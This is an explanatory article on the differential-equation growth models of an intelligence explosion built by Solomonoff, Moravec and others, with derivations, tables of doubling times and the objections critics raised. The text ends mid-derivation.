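# Early differential-equation models of an intelligence explosion: Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

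## Growth equations and the idea of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, repeating rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design machines better than themselves. Between 1985 and 2003, three computer scientists, Ray Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, wrote small sets of equations to model it. The equations track a quantity, usually computing power, that helps to produce more of itself. Depending on the form of this feedback, the quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, grows at an ever-rising percentage rate, or reaches infinity at a calculable date.

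### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

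The argument implies that machine capability will rise, but not how fast. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half as large as the one before. Capability then goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, improving for ever without reaching 2. Or suppose each machine is twice as capable as its predecessor but takes twice as long to design. Capability then rises roughly in proportion to elapsed time, which is not an explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that conclusion requires further assumptions about how much each machine improves on the last and how long it takes to design, which a growth equation makes explicit.

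Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought the word "singularity" into the subject. He first used the idea in print in a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, according to his own list of his non-fiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Vinge (1993) set out the idea more fully in a symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, arguing that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, and that beyond this point "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of technology approaching "some essential singularity", though von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

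Later writers stretched the word a good deal. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings, of which three matter for growth models:

- Very fast change. The economist Robin Hanson used the word this way in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), where it means "a period of extremely rapid growth".
- A limit to prediction. This is the sense in which Vinge wanted to discard models.
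- An infinity in an equation. A quantity in a model grows beyond every bound before some definite date.

These need not go together. A bank balance that doubled every week would grow very fast but remain predictable. Vinge described "an exponential runaway", but an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, and that some readers have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they took "singularity" in its mathematical sense. The more exact term for that sense is "finite-time singularity".

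### Constant and shrinking doubling times

A differential equation is a rule that gives the speed at which something changes, given its present state. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the example of an animal population that grows in proportion to its own size. Put some numbers to it: an island has 1,000 rabbits, and births outrun deaths at a rate of 20 a year for every 100 rabbits. The population is then growing at 200 rabbits a year. When there are 2,000 rabbits it will be growing at 400 a year. In symbols,

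dy/dt = k y,

where y is the number of rabbits, dy/dt is the speed at which y grows, and k is 0.2 per year.

Solving the equation means finding how many rabbits there are at each date, which we can do by working out how long each small gain takes. At a population of y, the rabbits increase at a rate of k y, so a small gain dy takes a time dy/(k y). Adding up these times from any starting size to twice that size gives (ln 2)/k, or about 3.5 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The starting size does not affect the result, so going from 1,000 rabbits to 2,000 takes as long as going from one million to two million. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, and the full solution is y = y0 e^(kt), where y0 is the starting population.

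Now let the speed depend on the square of the size:

dy/dt = k y^2.

Doubling y now quadruples the speed. This would happen if a community of researchers doubled in number and each member also became twice as productive. If k = 1, the starting size is 1 and time is measured in years, growing from a to b takes 1/a − 1/b years. The first doubling, from 1 to 2, takes half a year, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth. The total stays below one year however many doublings are added, so y passes every finite size before the year ends.

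The solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. This is hyperbolic growth. In general, y goes to infinity at T = 1/(k y0), so doubling the starting value y0 halves the time it takes.

### The power law

Both equations belong to one family,

dy/dt = k y^p,

in which the growth exponent p sets how strongly size feeds back into speed. A doubling of y multiplies the speed by 2^p. It also multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(1 − p), and most of the family's behaviour follows from that one factor.

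When p is below 1 the factor is above 1, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 0 the quantity grows in a straight line, and with p = 1/2 it grows like the square of time. When p is exactly 1 the factor is 1 and growth is exponential. When p is above 1 every doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, and the times add up to a finite total. The general solution for p above 1 is

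y = [y0^(1 − p) − (p − 1) k t]^(−1/(p − 1)),

and the bracket reaches zero, which sends y to infinity, at

T = 1 / [(p − 1) k y0^(p − 1)].

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, recalled his surprise that merely changing the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. He then looked at exponents only a little above 1, writing them as (n + 1)/n. These also produce a singularity. When k and the starting size are both 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n.

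For an exponent of 1.01, n is 100, and the curve becomes infinite at t = 100, whereas a pure exponential always stays finite. Each doubling takes 99.3 per cent as long as the one before, a difference an observer would struggle to notice. At t = 10, after some fourteen doublings, the curve has reached about 38,000, still less than twice the pure exponential's value of about 22,000.

### The blow-up condition and double exponential growth

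Adding up the time for each gain works for any rule of the form dy/dt = f(y), where the speed depends only on the present size. The time to climb from y0 past every finite size is

T = ∫ dy/f(y), taken from y0 to infinity.

If f stays positive and this sum is finite, the model has a finite-time singularity at T. Ord calls the finiteness of the sum the blow-up condition and states the positivity of f separately, but here the term covers both. Positivity matters because growth stops wherever f is zero, so the quantity never reaches any larger size.

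Within the power-law family the condition comes down to p being above 1. This can leave the impression that any growth faster than exponential must end in an infinity. It need not. Consider

dy/dt = y ln y.

The percentage growth rate here is ln y, which rises without limit as y rises, so y eventually overtakes every exponential. Growth of that kind is called super-exponential. But the solution is y = y0^(e^t), which is finite at every date. The logarithm of y is what grows exponentially, hence the name double exponential growth. (The starting size has to be above 1. At exactly 1 the logarithm is zero and nothing moves.)

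The table gives the time each doubling takes under the three rules, with k = 1 and a starting size of 2.

| Growth in y | dy/dt = y (exponential) | dy/dt = y ln y (double exponential) | dy/dt = y^2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.125 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.063 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.031 |
| All doublings together | infinite | infinite | 0.5 |

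The doubling times in the middle column shrink towards zero, with the nth doubling time behaving like 1/n. Their sum still grows without limit, though very slowly, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... diverges. Reaching 2 to the power of 1,000 takes 6.9 units of time under this rule, and reaching 2 to the power of 1,000,000 takes only 13.8. A finite-time singularity therefore requires doubling times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord argues that recent models of AI progress have tended to miss this middle case because they assume a power law from the start.

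### Three modellers and their choice of quantity

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) spent the whole summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wrote a memo there on inductive inference, the problem of predicting how a sequence will continue. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, dates his main discovery, a general theory of such prediction called algorithmic probability, to 1960. His growth model takes up about a page of *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). In the model, artificial researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, until the model reaches what he called the "infinity point".

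Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published his equations in two short notes on his web pages. The first, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), related computing power to a quantity he called "world knowledge". In October 2003 he replaced that note, which he by then found confusing, with the second.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published his "law of accelerating returns" in 2001. Under this law, as Sandberg reproduces it, a process such as computing attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

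All three built their models around computer hardware, for fairly good reasons. Intelligence has no agreed unit, but one can measure how many calculations a machine performs per second and what they cost. Hardware had also improved at an unusually regular rate for a long time. Hanson estimated that computing power had doubled roughly every two years over the previous half-century, compared with 15 years for scientific progress, 35 for consumption per head and 70 for population. Vinge based his own forecast largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware.

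Estimates of how fast computing was improving varied more than the actual rate did. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, which multiplies the computing a dollar buys by about 1,000 over forty years. Doubling every two years would multiply it by about a million. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but any date such a model predicts depends heavily on which one is used.

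The computing capacity of a human brain also provided a natural target for hardware. Solomonoff thought a machine would need at least that much to match human behaviour, and guessed that it would cost $10 million in 1985. A mailing-list post of November 1999, *Re: Hans Moravec*, quotes Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as predicting that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

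Hardware closes the feedback loop in a way that is easy to write as an equation. If a machine can do a researcher's work, the price of computing determines how many of these machine researchers a given budget will buy. Solomonoff added that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive but training the second would be very cheap, because one can copy the first machine's memory to the second.

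The weak point of this choice is software. Vinge expected that devising the software would be "a tricky process", with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain. He also described a scenario in which engineers cannot automate the growing complexity of design work, hardware performance levels off early in the 2000s, and the runaway never starts. Solomonoff's equations do not cover this difficulty, because they apply once a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability exists. He thought the general theory needed to build one could be one to fifty years away.

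## Solomonoff's 1985 model of spending, computing cost and research

Much of Solomonoff's five-page paper in the journal *Human Systems Management* concerns what must happen before machines can do research. The growth model is brief and comes late in the paper, but Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, called it "arguably the first formal mathematical model" of the technological singularity.

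### The milestones

Solomonoff divided the history of AI into seven milestones, one of them already past.

| Milestone | Description | Estimated timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
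| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and store the content usefully | The same as C |
| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's, in the fields the machine was designed for | A few years after C and D |
| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | Capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years after the start of the growth model |

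Nearly all the uncertainty is in the date of milestone B. Solomonoff called it the most critical bottleneck, and complained that the commercial success of expert systems (programs that apply many stored facts about one field) was drawing graduate students away from general theory. Counting from 1985, B could come anywhere from 1986 to 2035. The later milestones follow at much tighter intervals, so their dates are also uncertain by about fifty years.

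Solomonoff's equations leave out the self-improvement described in milestone C, though that milestone looks like the place where an intelligence explosion would start. The machines in the model stay at the level of a human researcher throughout, and growth comes from adding more of them. Solomonoff called milestone C a critical point and noted that researchers had made little progress toward it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

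For milestone F, Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers produced the advances in computer science, so ten thousand copies of a milestone E machine would roughly match them.

### Two equations in a loop

The model has two changing quantities and two constants.

- c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. It equals 1 at the start.
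- x is the computing power that a dollar buys. It also equals 1 at the start.
- R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community.
- A sets how fast a community of a given size makes computing cheaper.

The first equation describes buying:

dc/dt = R x.

The number of researchers a fixed budget adds each year is proportional to how much computing a dollar buys. When computing becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget adds ten times as many researchers a year.

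The second describes research:

d ln x/dt = A c.

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of x, written as the rate of change of its logarithm. Doubling the size of the community doubles this rate. Solomonoff set A from the trend he observed, so that computing power per dollar would double every four years if the community stayed at its starting size. The logarithm of x must then rise by ln 2 in four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 per year. The doubling time falls to two years when machines have doubled the community, and to six months when the community reaches eight times its starting size.

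The model produces an infinity only when its two equations are combined. The community would grow linearly if the price of computing never changed, and x would rise exponentially, as it was already doing in 1985, if the community never grew.

Written out, the research equation is dx/dt = A c x. Multiply both sides by R:

R dx/dt = A c (R x).

The buying equation allows R x to be replaced by dc/dt:

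R dx/dt = A c dc/dt.

Now c dc/dt is half the rate of change of c^2. Both sides are therefore rates of change of something known, and adding them up over time gives

R x = A c^2/2 + a constant.

At the start x and c are both 1, which fixes the constant at R − A/2. Since R x is also dc/dt, the result is

dc/dt = A (c^2 − 1)/2 + R.

The price of computing no longer appears, which leaves one equation of the form dy/dt = f(y). For a large community the c^2 term dominates, so the growth exponent is effectively 2 and the blow-up condition holds for any positive R. If R is zero, the right-hand side is zero at c = 1, so c stays at 1.

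Sandberg describes a similar loop in a model of human population that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. In Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, which is Solomonoff's research equation with people in place of computer scientists. Population in turn rises to whatever number the technology can support, so the limit is food instead of a budget. Kremer's model also has a finite-time singularity.

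### The dates of infinity

For this equation, the time to infinity is

T = ∫ dc / [A (c^2 − 1)/2 + R], taken from 1 to infinity.

For R above A/2, this equals 2 arctan(s)/(A s), where s is the square root of 2R/A − 1. A similar formula with a logarithm applies to smaller R. Solomonoff gave dates for three rates of spending.

| R | Solomonoff's T (years) | T by exact integration (years) |
|---|---|---|
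| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

In an online transcription of the paper, his three figures are all too long, by 0.10 to 0.13 years. Copying errors seem an unlikely explanation, since all three figures are off in the same direction. Calculating the curve in small steps would produce a lag like this, because each step misses some of the acceleration within it, but Solomonoff did not describe his method. The discrepancy does not affect his argument.

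The date of the infinity depends surprisingly little on spending. Cutting the budget a hundredfold, from R = 1 to R = 0.01, moves it from under five years away to a little over twenty-one. Even with no artificial researchers, computing becomes ten times cheaper in about 13.3 years, so a tenth of the budget then buys as much as the full budget did at the start. Dividing the budget by ten therefore delays the infinity by at most about 13.3 years.

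### From ten million dollars a year to a hundredfold gain

To date the model, Solomonoff started from his 1985 price of $10 million for brain-equivalent hardware. A community of ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million after forty years of falling prices. He started the equations at that later point. Spending $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of a community in the first year (R = 0.1), and the "infinity point" would follow about 11 years later. On the hardware figures alone, the equations therefore start in 2025 and reach infinity around 2036.

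This calendar holds only if the software is ready when the hardware is cheap enough, and Solomonoff's range for milestone B allowed the software to come much later. In his model, a longer wait for the first machine makes the growth afterwards more abrupt. If human-level machines became possible only in 2045, hardware prices would have halved five more times, and ten thousand machines would cost about $3 million. The same $10 million a year would then correspond to an R of 3.2, and the infinity would be less than three years away instead of eleven.

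Solomonoff thought the research community was very likely to grow by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years, which was milestone G, but he did not expect it to become infinite ("Infinity is a bit high", he wrote). To illustrate this growth, he imagined the major developments of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons and digital computers, all arriving in a single year. He hoped that the machines could explain the new technologies to people and predict their social effects, but he was not certain that people would use the predictions wisely.

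The exact solution for R = 0.1 suggests that the claim of a hundredfold gain is only a little more cautious than a claim of infinite gain.

| Years from the start | Size of community (c) | Time for computing power per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 3.8 | 1 year |
| 10 | 11.6 | 4 months |
| 10.9 | 118 | 12 days |

The community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold and then only about one more to grow tenfold again, reaching 100 times its starting size about six weeks before the infinity point. By then computing is about 8,700 times cheaper than at the start, and its price is halving every two weeks. The hundredfold figure depends on the last few months before the infinity point, so anyone who distrusts the equations there has reason to distrust that figure too, and a tenfold gain would have been a safer claim.

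### Four premises

Sandberg suggests that the predictions of such models may matter less than seeing how the outcome changes with the assumptions. Solomonoff's system is small enough for a reader to change one assumption at a time.

Solomonoff's model assumes that research speed is proportional to computing power. Ten thousand machines do the work of ten thousand researchers, and ten thousand extra researchers double the rate of progress. The second assumption is doubtful if researchers duplicate one another's work. If the rate of progress rises only with the square root of the community's size, doubling the community speeds up research by 41 per cent. The same derivation then gives a term in c^1.5 where Solomonoff had c^2. Because 1.5 is still above 1, the model still reaches infinity, but for R = 0.1 it does so after about 18 years instead of 11.

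A deeper objection is that something other than thinking may limit chip research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, raised a version of this in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined chip engineers suddenly receiving much more advanced computers, and guessed that "not all that much happens". Computing power might double every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because as far as he knew, computing speed and price did not limit the engineers' work. This doesn't refute Solomonoff, since the example concerns human engineers with better tools, whereas in his model the computers are the engineers. But computers that think fast would still have to wait for factories. Ord notes practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of faster chips, especially when it needs a novel method. Solomonoff's equations omit this delay, so an improvement lowers the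 price at once.

Solomonoff's model assumes that improvement never gets harder. A researcher contributes the same percentage improvement whether computing has become ten times cheaper or ten million times cheaper. Ord objects that sustaining hardware progress has required increasing amounts of labour. If Ord is right, Solomonoff may also have set A too high from the start. He calibrated it as though a community of constant size would have halved the price of computing every four years, but the community that achieved those halvings had been growing, and a constant one might have managed less. If improvement does get harder, whether the model still reaches infinity depends on how steeply the difficulty rises.

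The model assumes constant spending, which is conservative in one respect, because the owner of a research community that was doubling every few months would probably want to spend more on it. Eleven years at $10 million a year comes to $110 million, the price of eleven brain-equivalent machines in 1985. Raising R to 1, or $100 million a year, would bring the infinity forward by more than six years.

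The model's budget pays only for buying machines, not for the laboratories and factories that make the next machines cheaper. Ord points out that hardware progress has needed growing amounts of capital as well as labour. If the model included these costs, money could run out while researchers still had ideas. It is hard to say in which direction this assumption biases the model overall.

**Machines never wear out.** In the model, a machine bought in the first year works forever at full strength and costs nothing to run. This is false, but it has little effect on the result. If a fifth of the machines wore out each year, the infinity for R = 0.1 would come only a little over a year later. The delay is small because prices keep falling, so nearly the whole community consists of recent purchases in the last few months before the infinity.

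So the model still reaches infinity when duplication and wear are included. Rising difficulty and production delays threaten that result much more, and both affect whether computing can keep getting cheaper.

### Solomonoff's doubts and afterthoughts

Solomonoff thought the falling price of computing was the critical part of the equations. Infinities in science, he wrote, usually show that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. The price had kept falling only because radically new technologies had arrived: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then large-scale integrated circuits. He saw several candidates that might continue the trend through "several more orders of magnitude". For undiscovered technologies, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

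His scenario requires a good deal of that faith. Computing has to become 1,000 times cheaper before his equations begin to apply, and roughly another 8,700 times cheaper before the community reaches a hundred times its original size, a total drop of nearly seven orders of magnitude. The first drop takes forty years at the familiar pace, but the second, larger one has to happen in eleven.

After it was too late to change the paper, Solomonoff added two afterthoughts, which he expected to cancel to some extent.

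Solomonoff might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware in 1985 by a factor of 3 to 10. If the cost halved every four years, this would delay the starting point by 6 to 13 years.

The other was that he might have overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least the same factor and "probably much more". Two scientists who work more or less independently produce about twice as much as one. If they communicate very well they produce far more, even though speech gives each very poor access to the other's non-verbal ideas. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail, so Solomonoff concluded that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific productivity by much more than n.

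Solomonoff used this second thought only to adjust the starting size. But if productivity keeps rising faster than capacity, the feedback in the research equation is stronger than he wrote it, and the growth exponent of the combined equation rises above 2. This is the opposite of the square-root case above, where researchers get in one another's way. He gave a plausible reason for his view but no measurements, which may be why he left the equations unchanged.

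### The halving story

People often attribute a simpler account to Solomonoff, in which machine researchers work on making computers faster and then run on the faster computers. Yudkowsky gave this account in a 1996 essay, later revised as *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The opening lines, reproduced in the blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, start with the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. They then claim that it doubles every two years of work, and then every two "subjective" years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Two years after machines reach human equivalence, their speed doubles. They now do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... is four years.

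Yudkowsky combined this with figures for computing speeds and the brain's processing power, and arrived at a date of 2021. Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010) that the essay is now labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky endorses neither the date nor the argument from hardware trends in his later work.

Ord retells the halving story, with the same numbers, as Solomonoff's "toy model". Chalmers likewise credits Solomonoff with the argument for what he calls a "speed explosion". In a footnote that comes closer to the 1985 equations, he adds that Solomonoff also discussed a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Solomonoff came nearest to the halving story when he remarked that once the artificial community is as large as the human one, the halving time for computing cost will itself halve, from four years to two. His equations contain a budget and a stock of machines, which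 the halving story lacks.

Progress accelerates more slowly in Solomonoff's system than in the halving story. In the halving story, every researcher moves to new hardware immediately and at no cost, so the size of the workforce is in effect the same as the power of computing, and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. In Solomonoff's system, machines already bought stay as they were, and only new spending benefits from the lower price. Late in the process, the community grows only as the square root of x, the computing power per dollar, so each doubling of x takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before.

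| Doubling | Solomonoff, R = 0.1: computing power per dollar (years) | Halving story: machine speed (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.3 | 2 |
| Second | 2.3 | 1 |
| Third | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| All doublings together | 11.0 | 4 |

The starting rates also differ, since Solomonoff assumed a doubling every four years and Yudkowsky every two. But the pattern down each column would differ even if the starting rates were the same, because the power law's growth exponent for computing power approaches 3/2 in Solomonoff's system and is 2 in Yudkowsky's halving story.

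In the halving story, speed also increases only when a full doubling is complete. If the researchers could benefit from each small gain immediately, their speed s would follow ds/dt = (ln 2/2) s^2 and become infinite after 2.9 years instead of four.

Neither version makes any individual machine more intelligent unless greater speed counts as greater intelligence, and Chalmers prefers to keep the two separate. He shows that they could also grow together. If each machine needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and this can continue without limit, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. The 10 per cent gain is an extra assumption about what research can discover and cannot be derived from the price of computing.

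## Moravec's equations for knowledge and computing power

Moravec left money out of his model. He kept only the speed of computers and the knowledge that makes them faster.

### Humans alone, computers alone, and both

In his note of February 1999, Moravec used two quantities. W is "world knowledge" and V is the memory and speed of computers, and he joined them by assuming that

V = exp(W).

Here exp(W) means e^W, so each additional unit of knowledge (W) makes computers about 2.72 times as fast. Moravec also needed an equation for how fast W grows, and tried three. He scaled every quantity to remove the constants, which shortens the algebra but means the model can't predict dates.

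In the first case a roughly constant number of people work without help from computers, so knowledge grows steadily:

dW/dt = 1, which gives W = t and V = exp(t).

This is Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. It also sets the unit of time. If people working alone double computing speed every two years, one unit is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

In the second case computers do all the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

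dW/dt = V, which gives W = ln(−1/t) and V = −1/t.

Time here is negative and runs up to zero, where both quantities become infinite. Since V is exp(W), its percentage growth rate is dW/dt, which equals V. Computing speed therefore follows dV/dt = V^2, the rule for hyperbolic growth. Starting from V = 1, it becomes infinite after one unit of time, or 2.9 years, the same figure as in the continuous version of the halving story. Growth before V = 1 is extremely slow because only computers do research in this model. Computers with a hundredth of that speed would need about 285 years to reach V = 1.

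Moravec called the third case the most realistic. People keep working at their steady pace and computers add their own contribution:

dW/dt = 1 + V.

It is easiest to solve for V. The growth rate of V is now 1 + V, so dV/dt = V(1 + V), and the time left before infinity is the sum of dV/[V(1 + V)] from the present speed upwards. That sum is ln(1 + 1/V). Setting it equal to −t gives

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1) and W = ln V.

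When computing speed V reaches 1, computers contribute as much as all the human researchers together. V then becomes infinite after another ln 2 units of time, which is one doubling time under the old Moore's law. So if people alone double computing speed every two years, the speed becomes infinite two years after computers match their contribution.

The table uses that two-year doubling time to compare the third case with Moore's law.

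| Years before the infinity | V with humans alone | V with humans and computers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 14 |
| 0.02 (about a week) | 0.99 | 144 |

Ten years before the infinity, the two columns differ by about 3 per cent. Six years before it, the gap is 14 per cent, and the doubling time has shortened from 24 months to 21. Anyone measuring computer speeds then would have trouble distinguishing the runaway from a few good years for the chip industry. An observer could also have calculated the date of the infinity long before, since it is the date on which Moore's law alone, with no added help from computers, would have brought V to 1.

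The third case depends heavily on the plus sign. Because the equation adds the contributions of people and computers, computers can replace people entirely, and progress does not suffer if people become a negligible part of the workforce. If some necessary step, such as approving a design, still required people working at a fixed pace, knowledge could grow no faster than that step allowed, and V would follow an ordinary exponential however fast the computers became.

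The feedback is also stronger than in Solomonoff's model, where only newly bought machines are faster. Moravec assumed that every computer in the world improves at once, at no cost, so the growth exponent for computing power is 2 in his second case instead of 3/2.

### Innovations that multiply and innovations that displace

Moravec justified V = exp(W) by arguing that the gains from independent innovations multiply. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation needed for the same result. A better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, the basic switching circuits of a chip. A better kind of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, these three innovations would make the computer eight times as fast, and ten such innovations would make it about a thousand times as fast.

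World knowledge W has no natural unit, so the equation V = exp(W) partly defines one, as the amount of knowledge that multiplies speed by e (about 2.72). Read as a definition, the equation cannot be wrong. The real assumption is then that researchers of a given speed always produce these units at the same rate, which is built into the equation for dW/dt. Questioning V = exp(W) requires an independent measure of knowledge, such as the number of innovations.

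Moravec did question it. He wrote that the assumption "is surely too optimistic", because much new knowledge "steps on the toes" of older knowledge by making it obsolete or diluting its effect. A second sorting algorithm replaces the first, so a programmer who has both gets the speed of the better one and not the product of the two. He added that searching through a growing body of knowledge may itself take a growing amount of computation. (Economists use the same phrase for a different problem. In their models, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is researchers working at the same time who get in one another's way.)

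He responded by weakening the assumption step by step to see when the infinity would disappear. He first tried V = exp(√W), under which ten times as many doublings of speed require a hundred times as much knowledge, and the tenth doubling alone needs 19 times as much new knowledge as the first. He then tried V = exp(W^(1/4)), under which the tenth doubling needs 3,439 times as much as the first. Both equations still produced an infinity.

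The singularity comes much later if computing power grows more slowly with knowledge, which Moravec did not mention. If computers do all the research, starting from W = 0 and V = 1, the time to infinity is the integral of dW/V over all levels of knowledge. This is 1 unit for V = exp(W), 2 for V = exp(W^(1/2)), and 24 for V = exp(W^(1/4)). In general, for the mth root it is m! = 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × m. With a tenth root, the model still reaches infinity in finite time, but only after more than 3.6 million units. If a unit is a few years, that is longer than the human species has existed, so the singularity has no practical importance.

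### Between V = W and V = W^2

Moravec found that the curve "subsides" to an exponential only when V = W. Computer speed is then proportional to knowledge, so each doubling of speed requires twice as much new knowledge as the one before. If people still contribute, the equation is dW/dt = 1 + W, and knowledge starting from zero grows as exp(t) − 1.

He then tried a case that looks hardly more ambitious. The power of each computer grows in proportion to knowledge, and so does the number of computers. Total computing power is the product of the two, so

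V = W^2 and dW/dt = 1 + W^2.

The solution is W = tan(t), which starts at 0, reaches 1 at t = π/4 (about 0.79) and becomes infinite at t = π/2 (about 1.57). The tangent function has infinitely many later singularities, but only the first is relevant, because just after it the formula gives large negative values for knowledge.

Computers match people when W = 1, exactly halfway through the time knowledge takes to become infinite. People working alone would have reached W = 1 at t = 1, so computers shorten the first half by about a fifth. In the second half, they raise knowledge from 1 to infinity.

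As in Solomonoff's system, neither ingredient looks explosive by itself. If knowledge increased only the power of each computer, or only the number of computers, growth would be exponential. Moravec had expected no singularity between V = W and V = W^2, and was surprised when one appeared somewhere inside that range.

Sandberg describes the weakened versions as concave functions of knowledge, meaning functions that rise less and less steeply. The fourth-root version is concave only until W reaches 81, after which it curves upward, and W^2 curves upward from the start. A function that stays concave grows at most linearly, so it can produce at most exponential growth in knowledge.

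Hal Finney, who had recently presented similar mathematics, soon raised a more basic objection to the 1999 note in the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, along with friction and inefficiency in coordinating ever more computers and people.

The strength of Finney's objection depends on the version of the model. If the rate of knowledge growth is only the square root of computing power, then under V = W^2, dW/dt becomes proportional to W and there is no singularity. Under V = exp(W), the singularity still occurs, but at t = 2 instead of t = 1. Even a tenth root only postpones it to t = 10. The objection is therefore strong against the tangent solution, at which it was aimed. Under the original exponential assumption, diminishing returns of this kind only delay the singularity,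 so the question is whether innovations really multiply.

The economist Robin Hanson replied a few days later, in a post also headed *Re: Hans Moravec*, that the more serious problem was the attempt to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. Anyone can write equations with or without singularities, and he thought the best guide was the equations that had explained growth so far. The usual approach, he wrote, is to multiply together several factors, each raised to a power below 1. Raising any single factor then brings diminishing returns, but raising all the factors together brings increasing returns if the powers add up to more than 1.

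Moravec's squared term fits this scheme because its two factors, computing power per computer and number of computers, each have an exponent of 1, for a total of 2. If each exponent were 0.6, both factors would have diminishing returns, but the total would be 1.2 and the singularity would remain. If each were 0.5, growth would be exponential. Hanson's complaint was really about evidence, and it is fair because Moravec offered no measurement that would determine either exponent.

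### The ladder of logarithms

Moravec returned to the subject in October 2003 and replaced V and W with a single quantity, x, which starts at 1. If dx/dt = x^((n + 1)/n), the solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n, however large n is. The solution becomes e^t only in the limit as n goes to infinity, which Moravec noted is the classic definition of e^t.

No power of x separates the two kinds of growth, then, except 1 itself. To look more closely at the gap between x and the powers just above it, he multiplied x by something that grows more slowly than any power, a logarithm:

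dx/dt = x (1 + ln x), which gives x = exp(e^t − 1).

This is double exponential growth, which stays finite at any finite time. Adding 1 to the logarithm lets the equation start from x = 1, where ln x is zero. Squaring the new factor brought the singularity back. Moravec went on adding logarithms of logarithms, solving each equation with the algebra program Maple, and remarked that there "seems to be a pattern here".

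There is one, and a single substitution explains it. Let

u = 1 + ln x.

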